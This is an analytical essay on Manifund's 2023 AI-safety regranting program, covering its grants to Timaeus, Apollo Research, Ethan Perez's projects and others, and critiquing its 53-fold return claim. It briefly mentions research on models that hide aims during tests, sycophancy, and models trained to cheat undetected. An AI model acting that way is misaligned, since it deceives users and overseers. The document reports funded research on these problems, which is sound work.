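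Another reader pointed out that the risk of applying publicly depends on the applicant's name. An employer who searches for "John Smith" is unlikely to find one particular grant proposal, but a person with a rare name risks much more. The reader thought Manifund could at least make the pages harder to find through search engines.

In its announcement, Manifund advised people with sensitive requests to apply to the LTFF, the SFF or Open Philanthropy. In 2023 those funders used the kind of slow process that regranting was supposed to replace, so only applicants who could accept publicity could benefit from Manifund's speed.

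Manifund also made exceptions to its principle of transparency for people giving money. D remained anonymous. A reader commenting on the announcement asked whether that principle was compatible with having a pseudonymous regrantor, Qualy the Lightbulb. Qualy's grants would have been public, but nobody could have checked them for conflicts of interest without knowing who Qualy was. The problem ended when Qualy left the program.

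### Whether volunteers would spend the money

Gooen also warned that regrantors might not spend much of their budgets, because finding good projects is hard work. Chen called this one of his main worries. Some regrantors had received their budgets a few weeks earlier, and grants were coming more slowly than he had expected. He hoped the announcement would bring regrantors more proposals.

Gooen suggested changes that would have made the program more like an ordinary foundation. He wanted Manifund to pay regrantors as the sums grew, perhaps by letting each one ask for a fee of around 5% and leaving donors to decide whether it was worth it. He preferred working in teams, and liked the LTFF's practice of averaging its managers' votes. He also suggested a full-time researcher who would investigate applicants, follow up on grants and share the results with every regrantor. Chen liked the idea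 of competing fees and was open to hiring a researcher. But he thought speed mattered more than consultation for grants below about $20,000, and he wasn't sure what regrantors would still do beyond scouting for projects.

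## The first six months: what was funded and how it turned out

### A slow start and a late rush

In the first week after the launch, regrantors committed about $70,000 to six projects. Chen was disappointed with the amount. In Manifund's first newsletter, he suggested that regrantors were busy, that write-ups took a while, and that people were playing "funder chicken", each waiting to see whether someone else would pay. On 19 July, Manifund held an online "grantathon" with three sessions for writing proposals and getting feedback on them.

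Over the next three weeks, 12 projects received more than $600,000, about half of it in a single grant to Apollo Research. Manifund was now falling behind on replies to applicants. The payment service Wise had also closed Manifund's account, which made sending money abroad harder and more expensive.

The anonymous donor, D, reviewed the grants in September and thought they were somewhat better than expected. But most of the five regrantors D had chosen weren't spending much. Hubinger, who made nine grants, was the exception. The others had demanding jobs, and Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to justify the time needed to find projects. Many of the Future Fund's paid regrantors had also been inactive.

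Two weeks before the end of the year, much of D's money was still unspent. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave, whose budgets were about to expire, sent in a burst of recommendations. Until the expiry date, regrantors lost nothing by holding money back in case something better came along. Manifund thought it unlikely that the best projects had all appeared in late December, so the regrantors could probably have funded the same ones earlier or found slightly better ones.

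The rush also surprised the founders. They had given D's regrantors larger budgets than the pool could cover, and the December recommendations exceeded what was left. Manifund rejected two that it would have approved at another time and apologized to both applicants, who may already have been counting on the money.

### Developmental interpretability

In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues applied on Manifund for money to spend six months testing developmental interpretability. Most interpretability research examines a model after training, but this approach follows the model during training and looks for phase transitions, abrupt changes that may mark when its internal structure forms. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) had just set out the research plan. The team proposed to detect these transitions in models whose internal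 mechanisms researchers already understood, then compare what was forming at those moments with the finished mechanisms. They had no other funding yet, but had applied to Lightspeed Grants and the SFF.

The proposal came in through the open call. Weinberg liked it and offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at SERI MATS, gave $100,000. Abramovitch and Kidd gave smaller amounts, bringing the total from the four regrantors to $143,200.

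The team launched a research organization, Timaeus, that October, and the SFF gave it $455,000 later in the autumn. Timaeus went on to publish numerous papers. In a comment reviewing the 2023 plan, Vanessa Kosoy called it one of the most interesting research agendas in AI alignment. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026) reports that a later public request for $670,000 on Manifund's site raised $80,680, and that the team never attempted one of its four proposed projects. By then Timaeus had larger backers, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave it $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment organization that soon received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

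### Computing for Ethan Perez's projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner spent $400,000 on one request. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was supervising four projects by 11 full-time collaborators outside the company, eight of them from SERI MATS. Manifund's *4 different projects* describes the work, all of which concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI models to do what people intend:

- finding failures that come from training models on human ratings, such as sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear
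- testing whether people judge answers better after reading arguments that a model has written for and against them
- making a model's written reasoning a more accurate account of how it reached its answer
- creating models that respond to penalties for cheating by learning to cheat without getting caught, so that researchers can study how this happens

Perez told Aschenbrenner that a shortage of computing power and credits for commercial models was holding up the projects. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 within days. He respected Perez and thought speed was valuable, though he expected that much of the benefit might come from training junior researchers. On 24 October he added his remaining $200,000. By then Perez had reported that two papers were under submission to a major machine learning conference, one of them on whether human feedback causes sycophancy, and that the money would last about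 six more weeks.

The grant is good evidence that regranting can be fast. It is weaker evidence that regranting can find overlooked people, because Perez worked at a leading AI company and asked for the money himself.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, based in London and founded in May 2023, tests AI models for deception. It worried most about models that behave well in tests while hiding other aims. It wanted about $600,000 to hire three more researchers.

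In the comments on Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Chen argued against paying the full amount. He expected Apollo to have plenty of money already, and thought regrantors might do more good by being the first to fund new projects. Apollo replied that it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the SFF, enough to pay its existing team for around a year. It couldn't afford the people it wanted to hire, partly because several funders had assumed that someone else would cover the gap.

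Hume gave Apollo $200,000, Hubinger $100,000 and Abramovitch about $10,000. Hubinger had mentored Marius Hobbhahn, one of the founders, and said that his own ideal plan for a new alignment organization would look much like Apollo's. He worried mainly that it might grow too fast and that a small lab would struggle to get access to the best models. Hume valued research by Hobbhahn and a colleague, which had contributed to Anthropic's interpretability work. Abramovitch was enthusiastic too, but couldn't see why the SFF and Open Philanthropy didn't pay for everything.

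Manifund's ledger shows about $325,000 reaching Apollo by around the end of 2023, slightly less than the $335,000 the charity later reported. Apollo has since grown to about 40 people. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo's evaluations appear in the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models. The regrantors picked well, but their first $310,000 was about an eighth of what Apollo had raised by then. In a fundraising post, Manifund (2026) calls the grant less exciting than some others because it came after $2 million from larger funders.

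### Robert Long and AI consciousness

Joel Becker's grant to the philosopher Robert Long was much smaller and depended far more on what the regrantor happened to know. Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their interests could matter morally. Becker had shared a house with him for a couple of months in early 2023 and heard him talk about experiments that required access to the most advanced models. Long wasn't sure he should ask the AI companies for access, which Becker found "preposterous" given Long's expertise and how little the companies would have to provide.

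Long's application, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, was for five weeks' salary. Becker estimated that interviews, podcasts and job applications were taking up 20 hours of Long's week, or 100 hours over the five weeks. He rounded this up to 120 hours and gave $7,200, or $60 an hour, so that Long could spend that time on research. Other donors on the site brought the total to about $12,000. Becker disclosed that he and Long had lived together. He also admitted that Long didn't strictly need the money, and described himself as "extremely out-of-my-depth" on the science.

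Long finished a paper with Perez on whether a model's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status. He had started it before the grant, so the money probably sped it up. He later told Manifund that the grant had been "absolutely clutch". About a year after receiving it, he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It is harder to tell how much the grant contributed to Eleos.

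### Neuronpedia and the open call

The open call brought in 150 proposals in 2023. One came from Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had built Neuronpedia, a game in which players explain what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Chen's $2,500 grant paid him for work he had already done. In the comments on Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen praised the website but said he had little idea whether it would help AI safety. Lin soon received $25,000 from another funder.

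By early 2024, Lin had dropped the game and was working with Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher to whom Abramovitch had given $25,000, to turn the site into a research tool. DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. Chen considers his grant to Lin one of his most "prescient". He did recognize a good programmer early, although the tool that succeeded was different from the game he had funded.

### Totals and scores

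In 2023, Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects. About $2.012 million went to 54 projects as grants, and $45,000 went to 34 projects through impact certificates. Outside donors supplied $95,000 of the grant money and $40,000 of the certificate money, so regrantors directed about $1.92 million. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million across 27 projects, AI governance received $112,000, and biosecurity received $97,000, though some projects fall into more than one category.

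The founders had hoped that good grants would persuade people to donate to regrantors' budgets. About 40 people gave money to grant projects, but very little went to the budgets, because donors preferred to choose specific projects.

Manifund gave regranting 7 out of 10 overall and also scored the two groups of regrantors separately:

| | Chosen by D | Chosen by Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
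| Money available | $1.4M | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's score | 7/10 | 8/10 |

Manifund was grading its own choices against its donor's, but the figures show that the people with small budgets were more active. It gave the open call a score of 6 because screening weak proposals took constant work and regrantors generally preferred projects they had found themselves. It gave impact certificates a 7, even though they had moved so little money.

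### Becker's doubts

Becker published his own account of the five months, which mistakenly dates them to 2022. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking it for suggestions, and only Long's came from something he would have known anyway. He guessed that good tips come up mostly in person, and he had spent an unusually isolated year. He also thought $50,000 was too little to attract suggestions that a particular person should start a particular organization, which he considered the most valuable kind.

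He was happy with the grants themselves. He had been the first donor to nearly all of the projects, and most later received significant money from others. But he thought the returns fell sharply after his first $10,000 or so. He had known from the start that he wanted to fund Long, but after that, anyone backing him was betting on his taste rather than his private information. If other regrantors also start with the one project they know best, their early grants will make regranting look better than it would be at a larger scale.

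Manifund replied that most regrantors with $50,000 could spend $200,000 to $500,000 a year effectively. Becker was somewhat skeptical because more than 30% of the money had gone to MATS, Apollo and the LTFF, which he thought had little need of regranting. MATS raised $190,000, including $150,000 from Hume. A commenter attributed the LTFF's share to a matching scheme with Open Philanthropy, and Becker accepted that explanation. Despite his skepticism, he became more confident in regrantors relative to central grantmakers.

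Manifund later came to a similar view about large grants to established organizations. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review he wrote soon after joining the charity, Richardson (2025) picked out three regrants that he thought fitted the program poorly. Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a benchmark whose details were confidential. Hendrycks had put $250,000 into a publication run by his own Center for AI Safety, and Gleave had given $100,000 to SaferAI, which already had several funders. Hendrycks disputed his grant's inclusion, and Gleave defended his grant. Chen noticed that each was a large grant from a single, extremely busy regrantor to an organization that already had money. All three regrantors were among the five D had chosen in 2023.

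### The 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the regrantors would have earned from their grant to Timaeus if donations bought shares, as investments in a startup do. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted in all years. Manifund's fundraising post repeats the figures and argues that the Timaeus grant alone made all of its regranting worthwhile.

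Manifund says it treats all donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of equity every year. If an organization sells the same fraction of itself in each round, its value rises in proportion to the money it raises, so dividing one year's total by another's gives the growth in value. But startups usually issue new shares when they raise money, which shrinks the portion held by earlier investors. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in new shares in each of the next three years, its 2023 backers would have kept about half of their original portion, and their return would have been about 27-fold.

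The 20% is a guess. Manifund thought about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but chose a lower figure in case much of the credit belonged to Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and came from the British government's AI Security Institute. Only $108 million of the $160 million is guaranteed. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. Counting only the guaranteed money lowers the multiple to 36 and the value of the regrants to about $5.15 million, slightly less than the program's total cost.

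Funders also had much more to give by 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that most of the grants above $20 million it had ever made for global catastrophic risks came that year. Some of the 53-fold rise therefore reflects growth across the field. The calculation also measures money raised rather than research done, and Resolution was about a month old when it announced the grant.

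Manifund also had a reason to want a high number, since it was trying to raise between $2 million and $5 million for its next round. It chose its examples in hindsight, after asking the AI model Claude to rank its past regrants. That affects how well the examples show the regrantors' skill more than it affects the claim that one success justified the cost of all the grants, which already counts every other grant as worthless. *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, and with that many, a few would probably have done very well even if the regrantors had only ordinary judgment.

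The formula doesn't favor regranting over the slower funders. Because it treats 2023 as a single round, the SFF's $455,000 gets the same 53-fold return and would be worth about $24 million. The regrantors' advantage was paying a few months earlier, which the calculation doesn't include.

The earlier start may be most of what the grant achieved. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, though he wasn't certain. Hoogland told him that the regrant let the team start months sooner, and that he was "pretty sure" the regrantors' public support helped to win over the SFF. Hoogland was grateful for the grant, but he was also in a good position to know its effects. If he is right, Manifund deserves credit for the earlier start and for some part of the SFF's grant. Those effects could still be worth far more than $143,000, but the 53-fold figure doesn't measure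 them.
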